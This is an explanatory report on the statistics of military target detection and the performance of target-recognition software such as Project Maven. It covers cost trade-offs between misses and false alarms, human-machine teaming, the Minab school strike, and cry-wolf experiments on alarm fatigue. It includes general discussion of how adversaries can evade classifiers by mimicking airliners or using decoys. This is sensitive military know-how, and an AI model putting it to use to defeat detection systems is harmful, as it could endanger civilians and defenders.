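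Cazares asks for a "frank assessment" of the costs of both errors, including the intangible ones, before managers set a system's requirements. Doing this in advance would at least spare a crew from weighing passengers' lives against sailors' lives in under five minutes. It would also let people outside the armed forces see the ratio of the two costs and object to it.

### Fixing the false alarm rate instead

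Many engineers avoid stating costs. Instead, they choose the highest false alarm rate they will accept and look for the best hit rate within that limit. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the usual reasons: prior probabilities are hard to know, and costs are difficult or even impossible to assign.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test under a limit on the false alarm rate. *Integrated Sensing and Communications* (2026) explains that the detector should compare the likelihood ratio with a threshold, as in the cost-based rule, but the engineer picks the threshold that produces the permitted false alarm rate. With a d' of 3 and a limit of 1%, the threshold is 2.3 standard deviations and the hit rate is 75%.

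This choice still implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even though the engineer hasn't named one. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate it. A limit of 1% corresponds to a β of about 12. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, that threshold is best for someone who considers a miss 84 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 10,000 is hostile, the implied ratio is about 840.

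Even so, the method may suit people who think defenders must not impose more than a certain risk on civilians, however much the defenders would benefit. They can treat that limit as a constraint and refuse to exceed it for extra hits. They would still have to decide whether the limit applies to the risk for each flight or to the total across all flights.

Neyman and Pearson presented their method as a rule of behaviour that keeps errors below a chosen frequency in the long run. It does not show whether the hypothesis is true in any particular case.

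Radar engineers also hold the false alarm rate constant when they separate echoes from background noise. A fixed threshold works badly because the noise changes with weather, terrain and interference. In an example from Levanon's *Radar Principles*, doubling the noise amplitude raises the false alarm probability from 0.00001 to 0.056, a more than 5,000-fold increase.

A constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) radar adjusts its detection threshold to keep the false alarm rate steady when the background changes. It divides the space it scans into cells by distance and often by speed. For each cell, it estimates the background from the neighbouring cells, then multiplies that estimate by a factor chosen to give the desired false alarm probability. The result is the cell's threshold. If rain strengthens the echoes across the whole area, the threshold rises too.

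The false alarm rate stays constant only if the neighbouring cells resemble the one under test. *SA-GLRT-D* (2026), a paper on a new radar detector, therefore uses separate symbols for the false alarm probability that the engineer sets and the one that testers measure. The usual thresholds also control only an average over many possible arrangements of clutter and interfering transmitters, according to *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers* (2025). A radar could have a false alarm rate of 0.1% on nine days and 9.1% on the tenth, and still average 1%.

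In CFAR radar, a false alarm is an echo reported where there is no object. An airliner that the radar detects counts as a correct detection, even if the classifier later labels it hostile. A guaranteed false alarm rate for the radar therefore doesn't limit the share of airliners that the whole system labels hostile.

### What a second test adds

A crew can also make its alarms more reliable by getting more evidence. Suppose the warship, with 10 hostile tracks among its 10,000, adds a second test with the same 95% hit rate and 2% false alarm rate. If the crew fires only when both tests give an alarm, and the tests err independently, the combined hit rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the combined false alarm rate is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. About nine hostile tracks and four harmless ones set off both alarms, so 69% of the double alarms are real, compared with 4.5% of alarms from one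 test alone.

A second alarm adds much less evidence if the tests tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that the second test repeats half of the first one's 200 false alarms. About 100 harmless tracks then set off both, and only 8% of double alarms are real. In Bayes' rule, the second alarm's likelihood ratio falls from 47.5 for independent tests to 1.9, because the second test now goes off after 95% of correct first alarms and 50% of false ones.

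Testing each system separately would not reveal the difference, because both still have a 2% false alarm rate across all harmless tracks. Testers need to run the second test on the harmless tracks that the first wrongly flagged. Tests that use the same measurements are likely to share some errors. For example, two algorithms that both use speed and heading will probably both be wrong about an airliner descending towards a ship. A radar track and a visual sighting share fewer causes of error, and missile-warning networks similarly use both satellites and ground radar to detect a launch.

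Requiring two alarms also lets an attacker escape if either test misses it. The crew could instead respond when either test gives an alarm, which would raise the hit rate to 99.75% if the tests were independent. But there would be almost 400 false alarms, and only about 2.5% of all alarms would be real. That could be acceptable for deciding which tracks to examine more closely.

### Tiered screening

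In tiered screening, a cheap first test examines everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a better one. Cazares adds a second tier to the cargo scanner, which raised 90 correct alarms and 500 false ones among 10,100 items. The second scanner examines only those 590 items. It confirms 88 of the 90 threats and wrongly flags 25 of the 500 harmless items, so 78% of the final alarms are real, up from 15%. The hit rate falls only from 90% to 88%.

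The improvement comes partly because the first scanner raises the base rate of dangerous items from about 1% of all the cargo to 15% of what reaches the second scanner. The second scanner, which is the expensive one, also handles less than 6% of the cargo.

Cazares gives the second scanner a 5% false alarm rate on the items it receives. This rate could be optimistic, because the first scanner has already wrongly flagged every harmless item that reaches the second. If the second scanner flagged half of those harmless items, there would be 250 false alarms and only 26% of the final alarms would be real.

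A second tier cannot recover threats that the first tier clears. The 10 bombs that the first scanner misses go straight onto the aircraft. This favours a low threshold in the first tier, where a false alarm leads only to another scan, and a higher one in the last tier. In air defence, the extra check also takes up some of the time available to respond, so a false alarm in the first tier does little harm only while few tracks need checking.

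### Waiting for more data

The second test can also be another look with the same sensor. If the looks are independent, combining them increases d' in proportion to the square root of their number. A radar with a d' of 1 per look needs nine looks to reach 3 and sixteen to reach 4. With one sweep every 10 seconds, nine looks take 80 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 20 kilometres. Sixteen looks take two and a half minutes, in which the aircraft covers nearly half of the original 80 kilometres.

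With one threat per 1,000 tracks and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the additional seven looks raise the best hit rate from 77% to 92% and reduce the false alarm rate from 1.2% to 0.5%. The crew has to decide whether this improvement is worth waiting another 70 seconds.

A detector can update its likelihood ratio after each observation, and *Theory of signal detectability* shows how to build an optimum detector that works this way. The crew could fire if the ratio rises above an upper limit, dismiss the track if it falls below a lower one, and keep watching while it stays between the two. As the aircraft approaches, the limits have to move closer together, until the crew must choose based on the evidence it has.

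In *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, Swets and Birdsall tested people on a task of this kind. Participants chose how many observations to make before deciding whether a signal was present, and had to balance accuracy against time. They appeared able to accumulate information optimally, but some common training procedures led them to a less efficient method. Their decisions about when to stop also agreed well with the optimal model, despite a consistent bias. The experiment was preliminary, and detecting a faint signal is much simpler than judging a pilot's intent.

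Repeated looks at the same aircraft are rarely independent. An airliner that has strayed towards the ship will be heading towards it on every sweep. If each look has a d' of 1 and a quarter of the variance in its errors comes from a cause shared by all the looks, the combined d' can never exceed 2, however long the crew waits. A radio warning may be more useful than another ten sweeps, because the pilot's response is new evidence. The response isn't conclusive, since an innocent pilot may be listening to another frequency and a hostile one may reply politely.

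### A person behind an automatic detector

In many systems, a person provides the second test. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator who investigates when an automatic monitor raises an alarm, as on an airliner flight deck or in a power plant control room. They treated the human and the machine as two noisy detectors whose errors are partly correlated. Designers usually set the machine's threshold to maximize its performance alone, but Sorkin and Woods found that this does not give the best performance for the pair.

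When an operator checks each alarm, a false alarm does less harm than it would if the machine acted alone, which favours a lower threshold. But each check takes attention away from other work, and an operator with too many alarms may examine each one less carefully. In the earlier example with a d' of 3, lowering the threshold from the third row of the table to the fourth would catch one or two more attackers among 10,000 tracks, but would raise the number of false alarms from about 117 to 667. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could greatly improve the whole system by setting the machine's threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

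The classifier's output should also change how much evidence the operator requires. If the two errors are equally bad, then without a classifier the warship's operator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 before firing. After an alarm from the classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, independent evidence with a ratio of 21 is enough. If the classifier raises no alarm, the operator needs a ratio of about 19,600.

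If a miss is 100 times as bad as firing on a harmless aircraft, the likelihood ratio required from other evidence after an alarm falls to 0.21. The operator should then fire unless that evidence favours a harmless aircraft by nearly five to one. A human check protects an airliner much less in this case, even if the operator follows the rule perfectly.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated how well a person and a simple alarm can perform together. If each has a d' of 1, the best possible combination has a d' of about 1.3. It would be 1.41 if the machine showed its full score, but reporting only "alarm" or "no alarm" discards some information. A machine with a d' of 2 and a person with a d' of 1 reach only 2.06 together, so the person adds almost nothing to detection.

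These figures assume that the operator and the machine have uncorrelated information and that the operator gives the alarm exactly the right weight. An operator who trusts a poor machine too much, or a good one too little, can make the pair perform worse than its better member would alone. The operator may still be useful in ways that a calculation of d' leaves out, such as noticing that the system has the wrong map loaded.

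*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that information shared by a person and a machine creates a further danger. People often treat a machine's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both rely on the same evidence, and so count that evidence twice. If the warship's classifier has already used an aircraft's heading, for instance, an operator who multiplies the odds by 10 for that heading raises the estimate from 4.5% to 32% without any new information.

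In the model by Amin and colleagues, the effect of a machine's advice on a person's decisions depends on how much their information overlaps. With little overlap, the advice always helps. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak machine makes decisions worse, but advice from a strong enough one improves them. With a great deal of overlap, letting either the person or the machine decide alone is better. The model compares only the losses from wrong decisions and leaves out questions such as accountability, so it does not settle who should control a weapon.

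Designers may not know how human and machine errors are related. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines decision rules that must work despite this uncertainty. If the errors are negatively correlated, so that the person tends to be right where the machine is wrong and vice versa, a joint rule can guarantee an improvement. Positive correlation reduces how much of the machine's information the person can safely use. Errors are probably positively correlated when air-defence operators see the same radar picture as the software.

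### Limits of the theory

The calculations depend heavily on the shape of the distributions. Rudnick noted in *Detection in Non-Gaussian Background* (1958) that detection theories required a very elaborate description of the noise. When the noise followed a normal distribution, engineers could turn the theories into practical methods, with some assurance that these were the best. Nobody has shown that the scores of airliners, friendly fighters and lost private pilots are normally distributed.

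A small departure matters a lot when threats are rare, because the best threshold is far out in the tail of the harmless distribution. Suppose that one harmless track in 1,000 belongs to a group, such as pilots in distress, whose scores have the same distribution as attackers' scores. Testers could easily miss a group that small, but it would lower the share of alarms that are real from 75% to 43% at the threshold in the first row of the table, which weights misses and false alarms equally.

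The theory also needs separate cases with known answers. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, pointed out that laboratory studies usually show a still image with one target or none, while a pilot searches a moving scene that may hold several. Evaluators of target-recognition software had therefore begun to plot hits against the number of false alarms instead of the false-alarm rate. Turner had 12 people search infrared footage and scored them by both methods, which agreed closely.

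McClelland argues that the theory applies to forecasts as well as it does to detections, provided that people eventually learn whether each forecast was right. That is harder to learn when the forecast is about intent. If a crew warns an aircraft and it turns away, they may never find out whether it was going to attack, in which case nobody can say whether the alarm was a hit or a false alarm.

Some people will also refuse to put passengers' deaths and the loss of a warship on a single scale. They can still use the ROC curve without a cost ratio. For every 10,000 tracks in the example, a commander could choose between missing eight attackers with one false alarm and missing two attackers with 117 false alarms. Most people would find that choice easier to discuss than a value for β, although calculating these numbers still requires a base rate.

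The standard model also holds the hostile distribution fixed, but attackers can change it by flying at an airliner's speed and height along its usual route. Suppose that this reduces d' from 3 to 1.5, and that the threshold stays where it was set when a miss was treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The hit rate drops from 77% to 22%. The false alarm rate remains 1.2% because harmless aircraft are flying as before, so the crew sees no sign of the problem in daily use. Resetting the threshold for the new d' barely helps if the base rate and the relative harm of misses and false alarms are the same. The defenders need evidence that is harder to imitate, such as an encrypted transponder reply, although such a reply only identifies friendly military aircraft.

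## Tests: how accurately machines recognise military targets

The hit rates and false alarm rates in the warship examples are invented, but testers have measured real ones for automatic target recognition, the software that finds military equipment in images. It works on radar images, infrared footage, drone video and satellite photographs. It mostly tries to identify the type of object in the picture, not to predict what anyone there is about to do.

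### How a recognition test works

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter, describes the usual test. Testers set out tanks, trucks and other vehicles on a military range, record their positions and fly a sensor past. Image analysts use those records to mark each target in the pictures. The software then processes the unmarked pictures, and the testers count a hit when it reports a target close enough to a marked one. Any other report is a false alarm. Testers also include "confusers", harmless objects that resemble targets, to see whether the software rejects them.

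Testers make several choices beforehand that affect the score. They may excuse the software for missing a target that is mostly hidden, half outside the picture or under camouflage netting, which raises the hit rate. They also have to decide whether detecting the civilian version of a military truck is a hit, a false alarm or neither. The marks showing where the targets are in the pictures are expert opinion and contain some errors.

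The results usually appear as a curve of hit rate against false alarms per square kilometre, per video frame or per hour. According to the chapter, a curve from one test set does not predict performance on different data. Very low false alarm rates are also hard to confirm. To verify a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre, testers would have to know what every object was across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

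### The Air Force study of 2005

Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, reported on a study by the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board. It concentrated on synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed image and can see through cloud. Independent evaluators had run several developers' algorithms on images that the developers had not seen. The images showed 12 types of military target and 15 confuser vehicles from three angles and against several backgrounds, with doors, hatches and turrets in different positions. The table shows how the algorithms performed at two thresholds:

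| | Finding 90% of targets | Finding 50% of targets |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from background clutter | About 1 per km² | About 0.02 per km² |
| Targets assigned the correct type | 85% | 95% |
| Non-target vehicles called targets | 50% | 10% |

At the first setting, the algorithms found 90% of the real targets, but they also called 90% of the confusers that were about the size of a target targets. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so an alarm on a tank-sized vehicle gave almost no evidence of whether it was a tank. Dougherty took this as a warning against letting the software act alone near civilians or friendly forces, and noted that most development and testing ignored the problem.

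Background clutter was also a problem. In its worked examples, the board assumed that a surveillance aircraft covers 4,000 square kilometres an hour. At one false alarm per square kilometre, it would produce 4,000 false alarms an hour, more than one a second. The stricter setting would reduce that to 80 an hour but miss half the targets. With coarser radar images, the false alarm rate was up to 100 times too high for analysts to keep up with a Global Hawk drone searching at full speed.

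The board concluded that the technology could help image analysts but was not ready to choose targets for autonomous weapons. It recommended that an independent centre certify these systems before purchase, because developers tend to be too enthusiastic about their own products. The error rates are more than 20 years old and do not describe current neural networks. However, a modern detector can still get a misleadingly high score if the test uses non-targets that are easy to tell from targets.

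### Why a test full of targets is misleading

Suppose a test contains 100 images of each vehicle type in the Air Force study, or 1,200 targets and 1,500 confusers. At the 90% setting, the software would raise 1,080 correct alarms and 750 false ones, so 59% of its alarms would be real. Suppose the same software then monitors a road used by 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are targets. It would flag nine of the targets and about 5,000 harmless vehicles, so only 0.2% of its alarms would be real. At the stricter setting, 0.5% of alarms on the road would be real, compared with 80% in the test.

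This adjustment for the base rate assumes that the vehicles on the road are as hard to reject as the confusers. The test included only fifteen types of vehicle, too few to show whether that is true. Vehicles on the road may be easier to reject, since most are cars and much smaller than a tank. They may also be harder, if they include a kind of tractor or fuel tanker that the test left out.

Dougherty illustrates the problem with a detector that picks out the boys in a group of children by height. It will seem much more accurate if the boys come from a basketball team and the girls from a gymnastics team. Similarly, software that can distinguish tanks from trees may be poor at distinguishing tanks from lorries, so a test report needs to describe the harmless objects as carefully as the targets.

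### New places, weather and sensors

Changes in the images can also cause large errors. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes General Daniel Simpson on a program that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. It began with images of single missiles from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time. The angle, sensor and number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change caused the drop.

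The background can affect recognition as much as the target does. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying machine learning to drone video. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

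Engineers can fix some of these failures by retraining the models on new examples. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, describe how American teams collected more satellite images after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and had contractors retrain the models overnight. The models then began to find tanks in the column heading for Kyiv. But people had to notice the problem and label the new images first, and training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images.

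Changing equipment can also reduce accuracy. Dougherty describes a programme that replaced its sensor between development and production, after which its expensive library of target images worked less well. The board also expected camouflage and deception to raise the false alarm rate at any given hit rate, but did not estimate by how much.

Recognising targets from small drones is harder still. Manson told Bateman that target recognition on board the Pentagon's autonomous drones had not succeeded. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but they arrived late and engineers struggled to fit them to different aircraft. She also reported an argument for accepting more errors in a war at sea, on the grounds that most vessels left in a combat zone would be hostile if civilian ships had gone. This argument depends on a high base rate of hostile ships, so it fails if fishing boats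 stay behind or friendly ships enter the zone.

### Maven compared with human analysts

Early accounts of Maven's accuracy seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials, in the Middle East in December 2017. Manson reported on Somalia, where Maven arrived the same month. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software judged each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and that it picked up everything and the analysts soon stopped using it. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of her book, adds that more than half of its detections were wrong.

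Both accounts could be true, even of the same software. If a video showed 100 objects and the software found 80 of them and also raised 100 false alarms, its hit rate would be 80%, but 56% of its detections would be wrong. "Accuracy" could refer to either the hit rate or the share of detections that are correct.

In the best-known comparison with people, from early 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The software did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training images. The corps had been practising with it since at least 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reports that in an exercise that year, the program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it before a message went to a rocket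 launcher.

The 60% for the software and the 84% for the analysts were reported without false alarm rates, so they do not show what share of either's detections were right. The software could still have added to what the analysts found. If both figures are hit rates, and the software and the analysts missed objects independently of each other, together they would have found about 94% of the objects, though they would still have needed a way to reject each other's false alarms. During a raid in Somalia, Maven once spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

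These figures are now too old to describe the models in use, and later official statements have emphasised speed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced Maven's image-recognition models. Its director said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) that the models' processing delay had improved by 80% in a year and that the agency was sifting millions of detections a day. He said it was vital to tell combatants from non-combatants, but that the best measure of the year was how quickly the models reached a conclusion. At two million detections a day, an error rate of 1% would produce 20,000 mistakes daily.

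The agency had also accredited two models by then, and in 2026 it invited companies to submit more for a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accreditation could give buyers the independent check that the Air Force board wanted, but outsiders would need the error rates and test conditions to judge how demanding the process is.

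CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the recognition models from Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. The platform maps the models' detections alongside data from many other sources, and lets users choose a weapon and order a strike. CSIS reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, but gives no accuracy figure. Large language models now help users search and summarise the data, although Manson says they do not find the targets in the images. A recognition score therefore covers only one part of what a commander sees on the screen.

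### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the war began, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. It killed at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus.

The fullest account of the error comes from unnamed US officials and is summarised in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). According to them, the military had recorded the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images had long shown that its use had changed, and those from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they entered the information in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

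The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, which supplies the system, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are true, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

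Even if a recognition model had identified the building perfectly, the strike would still have been a mistake, because the record of what the building was for was wrong. In a standard test, the testers treat their own records as the truth, so the score cannot show that a record is out of date. If 0.5% of the records behind 1,000 targets were wrong in this way, five strikes would hit the wrong place even with flawless recognition. A second check using the same record would not help.

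Testers could measure this kind of error by planting outdated records among current ones and counting how many the staff and software caught before approving a strike. Software that compares new images with old ones might find some outdated records, but only if someone had connected it to the images and given it the task. The press accounts do not establish whether a recognition model examined the school at all, so Minab is evidence about the targeting process but provides little evidence of the models' accuracy.

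The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

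### Intent, adaptation and the crew

Even a correct and current label does not establish intent. *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions the Dismount Identification Friend or Foe programme, which counted a person on foot as identified if the software could distinguish the large weapon they were carrying from timber or a farm tool. A soldier, a bodyguard and a farmer could each meet that standard by carrying a rifle. Whitworth similarly told Defense One (2025) that "you need to have layers" of data to distinguish combatants from non-combatants.

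Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 US raid near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A recognition test would count the detection as a hit regardless of who was in the vehicle. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm, but the number of strikes it assisted is classified, so nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate.

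Tests also tend to ignore how an enemy might adapt to the software. The textbook chapter lists new tactics, countermeasures and decoys among the things testers wrongly leave out. An opponent who learns that the software looks for gun barrels, for example, can cover real barrels or fit drainpipes to farm trucks as decoys. Testers can include the tricks they know about, but the results may no longer apply once the opponent finds a new one.

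A test of the software alone also leaves out the people who approve its suggestions. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could mean the detections were good, or that the officer had stopped checking them. Whitworth said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a targeting cell of 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

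## Laboratory experiments: how people respond to alarms that are often false

An officer may stop accepting a system's detections if most turn out to be wrong. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or to fewer alarms.

### Threatened shocks

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, described a long series of experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus's *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

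In one version, warnings A, B and C led up to the shock over three minutes, and volunteers could protect themselves at any point before it came. Most who did so acted as soon as warning A began. Breznitz studied fear and protective behaviour separately and suspected that the timing of the decision explained how they were related. His next experiment therefore put people under time pressure. The distinction between fear and behaviour matters in a command centre, where an operator might no longer feel fear at an alarm but still carry out the drill.

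However, a cancelled shock is quite different from a detector's mistake. Later researchers gave people an imperfect detector and other work to do, and rewarded them for handling both well.

### Response times and the share of real warnings

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, had participants perform a tracking task while a detector occasionally warned of a dangerous condition. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses to the warnings. The researchers varied the share of warnings that were real. When 39% or more were real, most responses were immediate. When 25% were real, the lowest share tested, most responses were slow.

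The response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow, so an average would have described few of the actual responses. For example, a crew that responds to alarms in 20 seconds on average might take five seconds half the time and 35 seconds the other half.

The most important result of Getty and colleagues' experiment, which they called preliminary, is that participants' strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties. Responding slowly to a warning that was usually false let them earn more from tracking. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be a sensible response to incentives, and retraining operators will not necessarily remove it. With a larger penalty for slow responses, participants should have switched to responding slowly at a lower share of real warnings.

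### Probability matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied 138 undergraduates who performed a demanding task while alarms went off. In different groups of alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were real. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an insistent one.

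About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or almost none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss's 1993 dissertation on the same students, adds that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates modestly.

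Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are real. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are real and a person responds to 25 at random. About six of those will be real, so the person makes the right decision 62 or 63 times. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75 times. If missing a real threat is 100 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, ignoring every alarm is the worst of the three strategies and responding to every alarm is the best. Matching does about 25 times as much harm as responding to every alarm, because it leaves about 19 real threats unanswered.

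Manzey and colleagues found less matching in their simulated quality-control task. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm flagged containers of a chemical as possibly faulty. The students practised with feedback and then saw the alarm's actual error counts. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so the best strategy was to respond to every alarm if more than half were real and to none if fewer than half were.

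When 50% or fewer of the alarms were real, the students' average response rate seemed to match the share that were real. But of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to almost all. Among the 21 students whose alarms were 70% or 90% real, 16 responded to nearly every one. An air-defence commander who knew only the average response rate could not tell whether every operator was ignoring some alarms or some operators were ignoring all of them, and these problems would need different remedies.

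### Giving people a way to check

In three more experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students check each alarm against data that were always correct, but checking took time away from the arithmetic. The table shows the results when only 10% of alarms were real.

| Students in experiment | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Usual response when 10% of alarms were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No check possible | 1 | Ignored the alarm |
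| 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Checked it |
| 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Checked it |
| 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignored it |

When checking an alarm took eight seconds and participants had one other task, nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms. In the group with the most false alarms, 98% of decisions about alarms were correct. Nearly doubling the checking time made little difference. Adding a second other task partly restored the cry-wolf effect. Three of the 12 students in the group where 10% of alarms were real then ignored more than 90% of the alarms, although students in the group where 30% were real still checked most of them.

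Checking also reduced how much other work students completed. Where half or fewer of the alarms were real, students who could check completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, compared with 75 for students who could not. They also checked more than the scoring justified. Someone who follows the odds has the same 10% chance of error whether an alarm is 10% or 90% likely to be real, but students checked nearly all of the unlikely alarms and acted directly on many of the likely ones. The scoring penalised ignoring a real alarm and following a false one equally, so this difference may have arisen because students felt that missing a fault was worse, or that wrongly following an alarm was more excusable than wrongly ignoring it.

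These results suggest that crews may keep responding to an alarm that is usually wrong if they have time and a quick, independent way to check it. Air-defence crews seldom have a check that is always correct, and when the sky is busy they face more false alarms and more other work.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm can influence people when it is silent as well as when it sounds. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, which he called compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (staying at ease when it is silent). If a light warns of ice in the engine, for example, a pilot complies by turning on the heat when the light comes on, and relies on the light by not checking for ice while it is off.

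Participants in Meyer's experiment partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were but never stopped responding to worthless ones. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display participants were judging. A hostile symbol drawn directly on a radar track could be hard to ignore for the same reason.

Meyer later developed the distinction into a framework in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Designers could then accept more false alarms to reduce misses, and operators could still relax when the system was silent.

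In a study that Nautilus describes, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave online participants points to spend on protection against extreme seasons over ten rounds of forecasts. People whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than those with accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer trusted forecasts of safety.

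Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that compliance and reliance were not fully independent. They had 32 undergraduates do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automatic aid. An aid that gave many false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while one that missed many faults seemed to reduce only reliance. The aid with many false alarms also harmed overall performance more. One plausible reason is that people who stop believing an alarm start watching the raw data themselves, even while the alarm is silent.

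Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover, but their method could have hidden it. They varied the share of alarms that were real by varying how common faults were, so the groups that had the most false alarms also had the fewest misses. The greater accuracy of the silences could have offset any loss of reliance caused by the false alarms. Even a few misses reduced reliance in their second experiment. When the share of silences that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, students went from checking almost no silences to checking about 40% of them. When they had more work to do, they checked only about 9%.

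Wickens also co-wrote *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, on imperfect cockpit warnings of nearby air traffic. It reached a more favourable conclusion about false alarms. A system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on another task, while systems prone to misses appeared to harm performance. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because four false alarms per miss is a mild bias compared with the warship in the earlier examples, which has about 400 per miss.

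*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled 35 comparisons from 20 studies. It found that an aid that was right less than about 70% of the time was worse than no aid, and that reliability mattered more when people were busy. The analysis covers overall performance, so it doesn't establish whether false alarms make people rely less on an aid. The 70% figure is also of little use when threats are rare. The warship's classifier, for example, is right about 98% of the time, yet only 4.5% of its alarms are real.

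### Searching for rare targets

An operator who checks an alarm has to look for evidence of a threat, and people are worse at finding things that are rarely present, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

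Rare targets could lower people's sensitivity or raise their threshold for reporting one. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested this with X-ray images of baggage in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. As targets became rarer, misses rose, false alarms fell, and sensitivity hardly changed, which is the pattern a higher threshold produces. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) later found that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, so they miss some targets before they have looked at them properly.

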